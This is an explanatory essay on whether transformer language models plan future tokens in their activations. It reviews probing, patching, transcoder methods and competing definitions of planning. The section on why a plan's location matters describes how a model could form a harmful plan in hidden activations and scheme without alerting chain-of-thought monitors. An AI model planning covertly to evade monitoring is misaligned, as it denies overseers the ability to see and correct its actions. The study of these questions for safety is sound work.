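# What should count as planning inside a next-token predictor

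## How a next-token predictor works and where looking ahead could occur

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write essays, proofs and computer code this way. Researchers call such a model a next-token predictor because its output at each step concerns a single token.

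Some of what these models write seems to need foresight. A rhyming line has to end on its rhyme, and the first lines of a computer program have to set up what later lines use. Researchers therefore ask whether a model works out some later words early and uses them to shape the words in between, or chooses each word only when it is about to write it. Producing one token at a time is compatible with either, because the network does a great deal of computation before each token, and some of that computation could concern words much further on.

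### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a forward pass is one run of a transformer from input tokens to output probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the forward pass in a way that a lot of later work on how these models work internally uses.

The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token in the text. That vector starts off the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running sum: each layer of the network reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $x_i^{0}$ is the embedding at position $i$, the stream after the last layer is

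$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell} \left( \text{attention}_i^{\ell} + \text{MLP}_i^{\ell} \right)$$

with one pair of terms for each layer $\ell$. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. A last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. An activation is any of the vectors that the model computes along the way, at one layer and one position.

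The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and it does so through many small units, the attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every position $j$, takes a weighted average of them for the current position $i$, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream there:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O r_i$$

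The weights $A_{ij}$ come from comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at each position $j$. A head determines separately which earlier positions to read from and what to copy from them. The condition $j \le i$, called the causal mask, stops any position from reading later ones. The model therefore cannot literally look ahead, and anything it computes about future words has to be a guess based on the text so far.

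Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one layer of attention and no MLP, a transformer can also adjust its prediction based on pairs of the present token and an earlier one. Neither model can work out a word in advance and pass it to a later position.

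A full-size model has room to carry information about later words as well as the next one. Elhage and colleagues report that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and that embedding and unembedding mostly use a small fraction of them. The rest are free for other information, which stays in place unless a later layer deletes it. They also suspect that some of this space is often set aside for tokens other than the present one. The vector at a line break could therefore hold what the model needs to predict the first word of the next line and, in other dimensions, something about the last word of that line. This argument concerns only capacity and doesn't establish how trained models use the space.

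### What carries over from one token to the next

To write text, the program picks a token using the probabilities at the last position, choosing either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token and runs the model for the new position.

After producing a token, the model can still use the activations at earlier positions as well as the written words. The causal mask prevents new tokens from changing those activations, so the software stores what attention needs from them, and every new position can read from that store. The text fully determines the stored activations, so they contain no information beyond it, but they let later positions reuse earlier computation. For example, if the forward pass at the line break has already combined a rhyme sound and a topic into a particular word, later positions can use that word without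 combining the rhyme and topic again.

Attention at each layer reads what earlier positions held on entering that layer. A result computed at layer 60 of the line break can therefore reach later positions from layer 61 upward, but not at layer 5. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a standard transformer only the written tokens carry information from later layers back to earlier ones, since each new token enters at the bottom. The model can process many positions in parallel, but when each step needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how long the chain can be unless part of it passes through the text. A plan that stays inside the activations has to fit within this limit.

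### What training rewards

A model gets its weights by training on a very large body of existing text. At each position it predicts the next token, and a loss function measures how bad the prediction was. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total as a sum over positions. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}$ and weights $\theta$, it is

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big( G_i(x_1, \dots, x_i; \theta),\; x_{i+1} \big)$$

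where $G_i$ is the model's prediction at position $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training texts. For language models the usual $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. Training nudges the weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the sum.

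Each term in the sum uses the true earlier text. If the model gives "cat" the highest probability but the text says "dog", the next prediction still starts from "dog". This is called teacher forcing, and it lets the model process all the positions of a text in a single pass. In this phase, the model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes.

Suppose the training data includes a couplet by a human poet who chose the rhyme first and wrote the line to fit. When the model predicts the final word, its context includes the rest of the line, which already leads to the rhyme. The model can therefore predict that word well without having prepared for it earlier. When it later generates its own couplet, it also has to write the line that leads to the rhyme.

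Training can still give the model a reason to prepare for later words, even though the loss is a sum over individual tokens. Later positions read from earlier activations, so the loss on a late word also adjusts the computation at those earlier positions. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which useful early information could arise. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, while breadcrumbs are information that helps later although the model computed it only for the present token. Knowing the rhyme early might also help the model predict the words in between, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

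This describes the first and largest phase of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their work at length before they answer. In this phase, a reward for the final answer shapes everything the model writes before it.

### One couplet, two explanations

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the six words before it.

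Suppose the model improvises. It writes "His hunger was like a starving" because each word is likely given the words before it, and no activation before "starving" represents "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. At "starving", some attention heads bring in information about the sound of "grab it", and others about carrots and hunger. Both raise the score of "rabbit", and the model outputs it.

Now suppose the model plans. At the line break, before the second line begins, it combines the sound and the topic into a representation of "rabbit", perhaps alongside an alternative such as "habit". Attention carries that representation to later positions. There it raises the probability of "like a starving", because the phrase leads naturally to an animal, and then of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

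The finished couplet is the same in both cases. A high rate of successful rhymes doesn't distinguish them either. *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison of planning across several language models, notes that a system can handle rhythm and rhyme well enough with little capacity to plan, and cites earlier poetry generators that used relatively simple tools. The paper therefore looks for the difference inside the models.

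Some cases fall in between. The model might settle on "rabbit" halfway through the line, at "like a". Or it might form a representation of "rabbit" at the line break that no later position uses, so a researcher could find the word early even though the line was improvised. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku does hold candidate rhymes at the line break and write towards them, but they needed experiments on the activations to show this.

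### Finding a word among the activations

Such experiments need a way to recognise "rabbit" in a vector of thousands of numbers. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, which would make them a poor guide. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to stand for one concept. To find them, they use a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary model that learns a large stock of features and describes each activation with only a few of them.

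The dictionaries that matter most for planning are transcoders. A transcoder takes the input $\mathbf{h}$ of one of the model's MLPs and predicts the MLP's output. In the notation of Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}} \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{\text{dec}} \mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

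where each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the strength of one feature and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the predicted output. Training pushes the prediction towards the true output and also pushes most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. The second pressure is what tends to make the surviving features readable. A researcher then labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose scores it raises. To check the label, the researcher can set the feature to zero, or multiply it, and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

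Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. When they replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with their largest dictionary for that model, the most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded easy prompts, so this figure somewhat understates the overall match. A dictionary can lack the feature for a planned word, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the model didn't plan.

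Ameisen and colleagues also take the attention weights as given. Their method can trace "rabbit" information from the line break to a later position, but it doesn't explain why the later position attended to the line break. This gap matters here because the question of planning depends on later positions reading from earlier ones.

### Why it matters where a plan is

The concern for AI safety is that a model might plan a harmful course of action in the same hidden way as a harmless rhyme. Developers now let models work as agents, taking many steps with little supervision, and use monitors to catch misbehaviour. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the monitor is typically another AI system that reviews the model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning in which it plans them.

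A monitor that reads that text would miss a plan held only in activations. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look benign while the harmful reasoning takes place in activations. One reason Hanna and Ameisen give for studying latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write out, is that it could allow a model to scheme without alerting the people watching it.

How serious this is depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down. The limit on depth described above is reassuring because it forces long chains of reasoning into the text, where a monitor has a chance of reading them. *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026) reported that models struggled to discover complex multi-step plans entirely in their activations, and concluded that this leaves a safety margin for monitoring.

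That margin now looks smaller. In December AISI published results on how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models tested was about 6 minutes. This is a large increase in how much reasoning models can do without writing it down, but it doesn't directly contradict the April finding, because solving a set problem is a different task from devising a strategy, let alone concealing one.

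## Choosing a definition of planning to test

Researchers mean different things when they ask whether a language model plans. Some papers count it as planning when a probe can recover a later word from the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen don't consider that sufficient evidence and want proof that the early information changes what the model writes. Other researchers use "planning" to mean weighing several options. The same experiment can be evidence of planning under one definition but not another, so it helps to settle what meeting each definition would prove before looking at results.

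### Five standards

The loosest standard counts a model as planning if a researcher can predict later tokens from its earlier activations. *Future Lens* (2023) compared several methods for predicting a model's output several tokens ahead from a single activation, at one layer and one position. Success shows that the activation contains information about later tokens, but the model may never use that information. Hanna and Ameisen note that *Future Lens* doesn't call its result planning.

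Pre-caching, which Wu and colleagues contrast with breadcrumbs, is a standard for how the model uses its computation. Evidence of it would show that training has made the model do some computation to help predict later tokens, possibly making its prediction of the next one worse. This computation needn't involve any particular later word. For example, a model could store a general fact about the topic because such facts tend to be useful eventually.

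Under the forward-planning standard, a model plans when an early representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. Changing the representation should therefore change the word. This would show that the model had selected the word, at least provisionally, before reaching its position in the text.

Backward planning means that this representation also shapes the words in between, so that the later word fits. In the carrot couplet, the phrase "like a starving" would have to depend partly on "rabbit". This is close to the ordinary meaning of planning, which is working back from a goal to the steps that lead to it.

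The most demanding standard requires the model to compare several continuations and pick one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, borrow the idea from control engineering that a good planner keeps several possible futures open and compares them before committing. They call such a planner branch-aware. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which looks for planning inside an agent trained by trial and error, spells out the comparison: the agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

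Evaluation is the hard part to show, because it requires evidence that the model worked out where each candidate would lead and preferred one for that reason. The two candidates that Lindsey and colleagues found at the line break, "rabbit" and "habit", don't yet show this. Showing that the model ranks its options isn't enough either, because every next-token predictor ranks all possible next tokens by probability.

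These standards can't be neatly ranked from weak to strong. Suppose a model writes "an" because it expects the next word to be "accountant". This is backward planning, but expecting "accountant" helps the model with its next prediction, "an", so it could learn to do this without pre-caching. A study that looks only for computation that doesn't help with the next prediction would miss it.

Planning can also be tested without looking inside the model. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) measures planning from an agent's behaviour, for example by checking whether the agent solves more puzzles in the game Sokoban when given extra time to think before committing to a strategy. This approach is reasonable for a game, but it wouldn't settle the case of the carrot couplet.

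### Three formal definitions

Three papers turn the forward and backward standards into something testable, and all of them build on the rhyming study by Lindsey and colleagues.

In Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model given $n$ tokens engages in latent planning if it has a representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions. The forward condition is that the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, so $t$ can't be the next token. The backward condition is that the representation also causes the model to write a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning one that makes room for it.

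*What's the plan?* defines forward planning as creating an early representation that encodes properties of a later goal token, such as its rhyme, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the tokens leading up to the goal. The planning succeeds if the representation helps cause the goal token and those tokens make the goal more likely.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, work with single features from a sparse dictionary. Suppose the model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature is a future-token encoding for $y_m$ if $y_m$ is among the $K$ tokens that the feature promotes most strongly. To find out whether the feature matters, the researchers subtract a multiple of its direction from the residual stream at an earlier position and let the model write the continuation again.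 The feature has precursor influence on $y_m$ if:

- the next token, $y_n$, changes
- at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes
- $y_m$ disappears from the output.

Nainani and colleagues count a model as planning if a single feature both encodes a later token (future-token encoding) and influences the tokens leading up to it (precursor influence). If the feature encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token is due, they call it improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or the edit turns the output into nonsense.

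These similar definitions can give different results, partly because they define "forward planning" differently. *What's the plan?* requires only an early representation that encodes the goal, and adds causation only when it defines success. Hanna and Ameisen make causation part of forward planning itself. Their definition is more useful, because without a causal requirement, forward planning is hard to tell apart from reading a later token with a probe.

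They also differ on what has to happen to the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen require those words to suit the later word, and *What's the plan?* requires them to raise its probability. Nainani and colleagues require only that the words change. That is much easier to check but proves less, since removing a feature can disturb a sentence for reasons unrelated to its ending.

In another respect, Nainani and colleagues are stricter, because they require the next token to change. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The first three words stayed the same, so on this definition the "rabbit" representation could count as planning while the model predicts "like", but not while it predicts "His". Read literally, the definition also excludes "an accountant",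 because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" that could change. Hanna and Ameisen treat that phrase as a basic example of planning.

Nainani and colleagues list the assumptions behind their definition and don't present it as complete. One assumption, which is open to dispute, is that planning for a later token always affects the tokens in between.

### Three simple cases

Hanna and Ameisen use three examples to show what goes wrong with looser definitions. The examples are also useful for checking the other standards, if we assume that each model works in the simplest way that would produce its output.

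The first case is a model that always outputs the same token. A probe would predict its later tokens perfectly, but so would guessing that token every time without using the activations. Comparing the probe with a guess based on token frequencies is therefore enough to rule this case out. The model has nothing to prepare, and its early representations don't affect what it writes.

A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is harder to rule out as a case of planning. Its later tokens vary, so a probe can easily beat a guess based on token frequencies. At "6", the probe can predict that the model will output 12 three steps later, although the model only adds two to the last number at each step.

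A careless causal test could also give a false positive for planning on this model. If a researcher edits the activation at "6" so that the model writes 9 instead of 8, and the model goes on adding two, it will write 11, 13 and 15. The edit changes the next token and the ones after it, and 12 never appears, so it has every effect that precursor influence requires. But this isn't planning, because the edited activation represented 6, not 12. Forward planning needs an early representation of the later word itself, and many early activations affect later words without representing them. This case might even pass the future-token encoding test if the feature promoted numbers in general and 12 happened to be among its top $K$ tokens.

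The last example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the name of the capital.

It is unclear whether the Texas case involves pre-caching. Working out "Austin" early doesn't help predict "is", so it seems to serve a later token. But the model might retrieve facts about Texas whenever the word appears, because in other texts those facts help predict the next token. Wu and colleagues treat pre-caching as a property of an architecture and a dataset together, so a single sentence can't show whether it is happening.

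| Standard | Always outputs one token | Counts 0, 2, 4, 6 | "The capital of Texas is Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later tokens are readable | Yes, but a constant guess does as well | Yes | Yes, if the model represents "Austin" at "Texas" |
| Pre-caching | No | No | Unclear |
| Forward planning | No | No | Yes, if removing that representation prevents "Austin" |
| Backward planning | No | No | No |
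| Comparing continuations | No | No | No |

### Why reading a later word isn't enough

The counting model is artificial, and one could object that real language models probably use any information they hold about a later word. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by giving models the opening sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which of four animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first.

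Next they replaced the activations at that token in every layer with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tested switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The probe may have been picking up cues in the story that make a fox more likely than a bear, and the model could use the same cues later, when it reaches the animal. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed at a position that has little influence on the outcome, but it doesn't rule out a plan stored at other positions, which were left untouched.

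*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) has separate terms for the two findings. A "planning-compatible representation" is one from which a probe can read the later word much better than from other positions. At a "causally active planning site", swapping in an activation from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models studied, the line break had a planning-compatible representation but was not a causally active planning site. Probing is still a good way to find activations worth swapping, but a claim about planning needs evidence from the swap as well.

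### The constant-time objection

A more general objection is that a next-token predictor is the wrong kind of system to plan at all. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a system that spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is the yes-or-no question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No time limit is long enough for every such question, and when the answer is no, a search for a proof may never end. A language model takes no longer to answer a hard question than an easy one, so it can't be working out the answer in every case.

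Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model can take as long as it needs by writing out its reasoning. They reply that this changes the nature of the original prompt or training. Their reply is fair enough for latent planning, because a plan in the written reasoning isn't latent. Their paper also reports that GPT-4 produced correct, executable plans only about 12% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the argument about time doesn't depend on that score.

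I think the argument is sound as far as it goes.

It rules out a procedure that finds a correct plan for every problem, however hard, within one forward pass, but it still allows a model to hold one rhyme in its activations for half a line, which takes a small, fixed amount of work. *What's the plan?* similarly replies that models could plan in simple, heuristic ways, much as people do when they speak, even though people's general planning abilities are limited too.

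Research on speech supports the comparison. *Scope of Message Planning* (Konopka, 2025) reports a consensus that speakers prepare what they say in chunks smaller than the whole utterance, and plan less far ahead under time pressure or mental load. In Konopka's own experiment, people described pictures with sentences such as "The tailor is cutting the dress". Some pictures contained a second dress, so the speaker had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". The complexity of this final phrase affected when people began to speak and where they looked beforehand, so they had evidently taken in something about the end of the sentence before they started it.

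So partial planning counts as planning in people, and it would be odd to hold language models to a higher standard. The comparison is limited, though, because a speaker can pause longer before a difficult sentence, while a model has the same number of layers for every token.

### Whether the backward condition is too strict

Konopka's speakers also raise a problem for backward planning. The words "The tailor is cutting" are the same whichever dress comes next. The speakers had begun to plan the ending, but the plan did not affect the words before it, so a test of those words alone would miss the plan. Hanna and Ameisen themselves called their definition "stringent" in an earlier version of *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*.

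The argument for requiring backward planning is that otherwise recalling "Austin" two tokens early would count as planning, even though it involves no reasoning about how to get to that word. But failing to find backward planning means little if the words in between would be the same for any ending, so a fair test needs endings that require different words before them.

It therefore makes sense to reserve "latent planning" for cases that meet both the forward and the backward condition, and to report forward planning separately when that is all the evidence shows. Forward planning alone could still matter for safety. If a model had selected a harmful last step while every earlier step was routine, detecting the plan would be useful even though it had not changed those steps.

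Each standard calls for a different kind of experiment:

| Standard | Test that bears on it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later tokens are readable | Train a probe on early activations and compare it with guesses from token frequencies and from the text alone | Whether the model uses the information |
| Pre-caching | Compare ordinary training with myopic training and measure the myopia gap | Which later words, if any, the model prepares for |
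| Forward planning | Edit an early representation of the later word by steering or patching, and see whether that word changes | Whether the words in between depend on it |
| Backward planning | Make the same edit and check whether the words in between now suit the new ending better | Whether the model considered any other ending |
| Comparing continuations | Look for several candidates in the activations, then change how good one of them looks and see whether the choice changes | How many steps ahead the model evaluates each candidate |

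## Reading future tokens from a model's activations

A probe is the easiest way to look for a later word inside a model, and much of the early evidence for latent planning came from probes. Training one takes only some text and the activations the model computes on it. Interpreting the score is harder, because a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to planning.

### Training a probe for the token k steps ahead

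The probes that Ma and Rui trained on ordinary text show the usual recipe. They gave each model passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and let it write on, always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). At each layer $\ell$ and position $i$ they stored the activation $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}$ and paired it with the token $k$ positions later, so $k=1$ means the next token. The probe turns an activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

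$$f(\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}) = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i} + \mathbf{b})$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to raise the probability of the right token and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers train a separate probe for each combination of layer and distance. They then measure accuracy on new passages, for example by counting how often the right token is among the five that the probe ranks most probable.

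This is a linear probe. Other studies use a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can find patterns that a linear probe misses but can also compute more of the prediction itself. Even a linear probe can be large. For Qwen3-32B, $W$ has 151,936 rows, one for each token, and 5,120 columns, or about 778 million numbers.

The probe's power matters because, under greedy decoding, the prompt completely determines the response. A probe able to redo the model's own computation could predict the response from the prompt's raw words, even if the model had worked out nothing in advance. The interesting question is therefore whether the model has already put information about later tokens into a form that a simple probe can read.

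### What the score has to beat

Token frequencies set the lowest bar. Commas and "the" are so common that a probe can score above zero by guessing them every time.

Short word sequences set a higher baseline. At "United", a probe can guess that the token two steps ahead is "of" just by recovering the current token from the activation, because "United States of" is a common phrase. The usual comparison is a bigram table, which records which token tends to follow which.

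A fair test also needs a baseline that predicts future tokens from the visible text alone. If a story opens in a forest, a fox is more likely to appear in it than a parrot, and a simple text classifier could learn this without the model's activations. Only the probe's margin over such a classifier is evidence about what the model has computed.

Control tasks address a different worry, which is that the probe has learned the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), for probes that read grammatical properties such as parts of speech. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Since the labels are made up, the model can't have learned them, and a probe that predicts them well on new sentences must have memorised which word goes with which label. *Understanding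 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

Selectivity is an imperfect measure of memorisation, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task differs too much from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single label in the control task, where the best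 strategy is pure memorisation.

A control is most useful when it tests for the specific shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate activations linked to success from those linked to failure. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat it by 0.284 on average, and those on Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.263.

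The equivalent for a story would be to shuffle the animal labels among stories with similar openings. A probe that detected only the setting would be as accurate on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues predicted the output of GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model, up to four tokens ahead from a single activation.

They trained two kinds of linear probe. One predicts the later token directly. The other predicts the model's final-layer activation at the later position, which GPT-J's unembedding then converts into a token.

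The researchers also tried transplanting an activation into another run of the model. For example, they could take the activation at "in" from "Madison Square Garden is located in" and put it at the end of an unrelated prompt such as "Tell me something about". If the model then writes "New York City", the activation must have carried information about more than the next token. Handwritten prompts worked poorly, so they replaced the words with ten vectors, trained separately for each layer to make the continuation match the original as closely as possible. They called this the learned prompt.

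The learned prompt was the most accurate method, peaking at just over 48%, while the bigram baseline for the token two steps ahead reached 20.1%. Much of this advantage came from the learned prompt rather than from information a linear probe could read. At layer 14, when the activation came from a lowercase token that started a new word, the learned prompt was right 51.9% of the time. The two linear probes were right 26.4% and 20.8% of the time, little better than the bigram baseline.

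Accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. This fits the idea that the residual stream carries several kinds of information, and that the model removes some of it towards the end to make room for information about the next token.

The 48% figure doesn't isolate the contribution of the transplanted activation, because the learned-prompt run, as *Future Lens* defines it, also receives the tokens in between. When it has to produce "York", it has already been given "New", and its remaining layers can use that word as any language model would. A control with the same trained vectors and an activation from an unrelated text would show how much the transplanted activation added. The bigram table is a weaker comparison, since GPT-J has learned far more about English than which word follows which.

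The researchers also sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. Accuracy rose steeply with the model's confidence in its next token. Two steps ahead, accuracy was 26% when that confidence was below 30% and 95% when it was above 90%. In one example, an activation at layer 25 for the prompt "Marty McFly from" yields "Back to the Future". A model that has recognised a famous title can supply the rest of it one token at a time, so reading the title early from an activation is weak evidence of a plan.

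### Attributes of a whole response

A few tokens is a short distance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether the activations at the end of a prompt predict properties of the entire response. They chose six:

- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
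- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question is correct
- whether it correctly accepts or rejects a factual statement.

The researchers used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer. For each task, the researchers tried every layer of the model and eleven probe widths, and reported the test score of the best combination.

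For the two numerical attributes, they reported the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true values, which is 1 if the probe puts the responses in exactly the right order and about 0 if its predictions are random. They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another.

| Model | Length, same dataset | Length, new dataset | Steps, same dataset | Steps, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
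| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B (base) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

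On the other four attributes, the probes beat random guessing in both base and tuned models. Small networks were enough, as scores stopped improving at a width of about 8 to 32, depending on the kind of attribute. This makes it less likely that the probes were memorising examples.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of the response while reading the prompt. They recognized that a probe could rely on shortcuts. For example, if a model may answer in French or English, a probe that detects the language can tell "oui" from "yes" even if the model hasn't settled on an answer. They therefore called for the analysis to be done before the final choice, so that the first word of the response wouldn't reveal it.

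This rules out shortcuts based on the first word, but not those based on the prompt. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem invites a longer reply than a request for a date. A person could also estimate the number of steps in a maths problem by reading it. Random guessing is therefore too weak a baseline, and a model that predicts length from the wording of the question would be a better one. The drop in performance on new datasets also suggests that the probes had partly learned what was typical of one set of prompts.

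The multiple-choice result is harder to dismiss, because the wording of a question rarely reveals whether the right option is labelled B or D. If a probe can read the letter, that suggests the model has done much of the computation needed to answer before it starts its explanation. But the model might still work out the answer again at the end and never use the earlier result.

Dong and colleagues also added partial responses to their training data, cut off several tokens before the key information, such as the animal's name. Some of the reported accuracy may therefore come from positions where the response was already well under way.

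The same detail offers another explanation for one of their more striking findings. When they applied the probes at successive points in a response, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They took this to mean that the model outlines its answer, turns to local word choice and then returns to the outline. But if the probes were trained mostly on activations from the start of a response and from just before the key word, they would probably be least accurate in the middle even if the model did no such outlining.

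Finally, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own response length or choice of animal, and the models did far worse than the probes. The researchers take this to mean that models encode more about their plans than they can report. The comparison favors the probes, though, because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models got at most a few in the prompt.

### Testing the animal stories with an intervention

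Dong and colleagues left open whether the activations they probed influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested for such influence in the animal-story experiment from the previous section. They started with 1,000 stories and kept those with the model's four most common animals, usually at least 600. A probe with a hidden layer of width 64 could predict the coming animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, but replacing those activations rarely produced the intended change.

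On Llama-3 8B, the probe did about as well as in the original study, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 after the first layer. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5. The probe's low score at the first layer is expected, because every prompt ends with the same instruction. The last token is therefore always the same, and the probe can use only what attention has brought in from the story.

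The substituted activations came from a random prompt that had led to a different animal. Replacing every layer forces the model to start with the first word of that prompt's continuation, and any later position that attends to the end of the original prompt reads the substituted activations.

The output switched to the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases, and to any different animal in under 30%. If the intervention merely disturbed the model, and each new animal was a random one of the other three, about a third of the changes would match the other prompt by chance. A change rate of just under 30% would then give just under 10% matches. The results therefore contain little sign that the substituted activations carried a particular animal. Llama-3 8B did respond more than the Qwen3 models, so the effect may not be zero in every model.

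Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the task requires planning. One output was "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", where almost any small animal could have replaced the fox. They acknowledge that several features may jointly determine the animal, in which case an intervention would have to change all of them.

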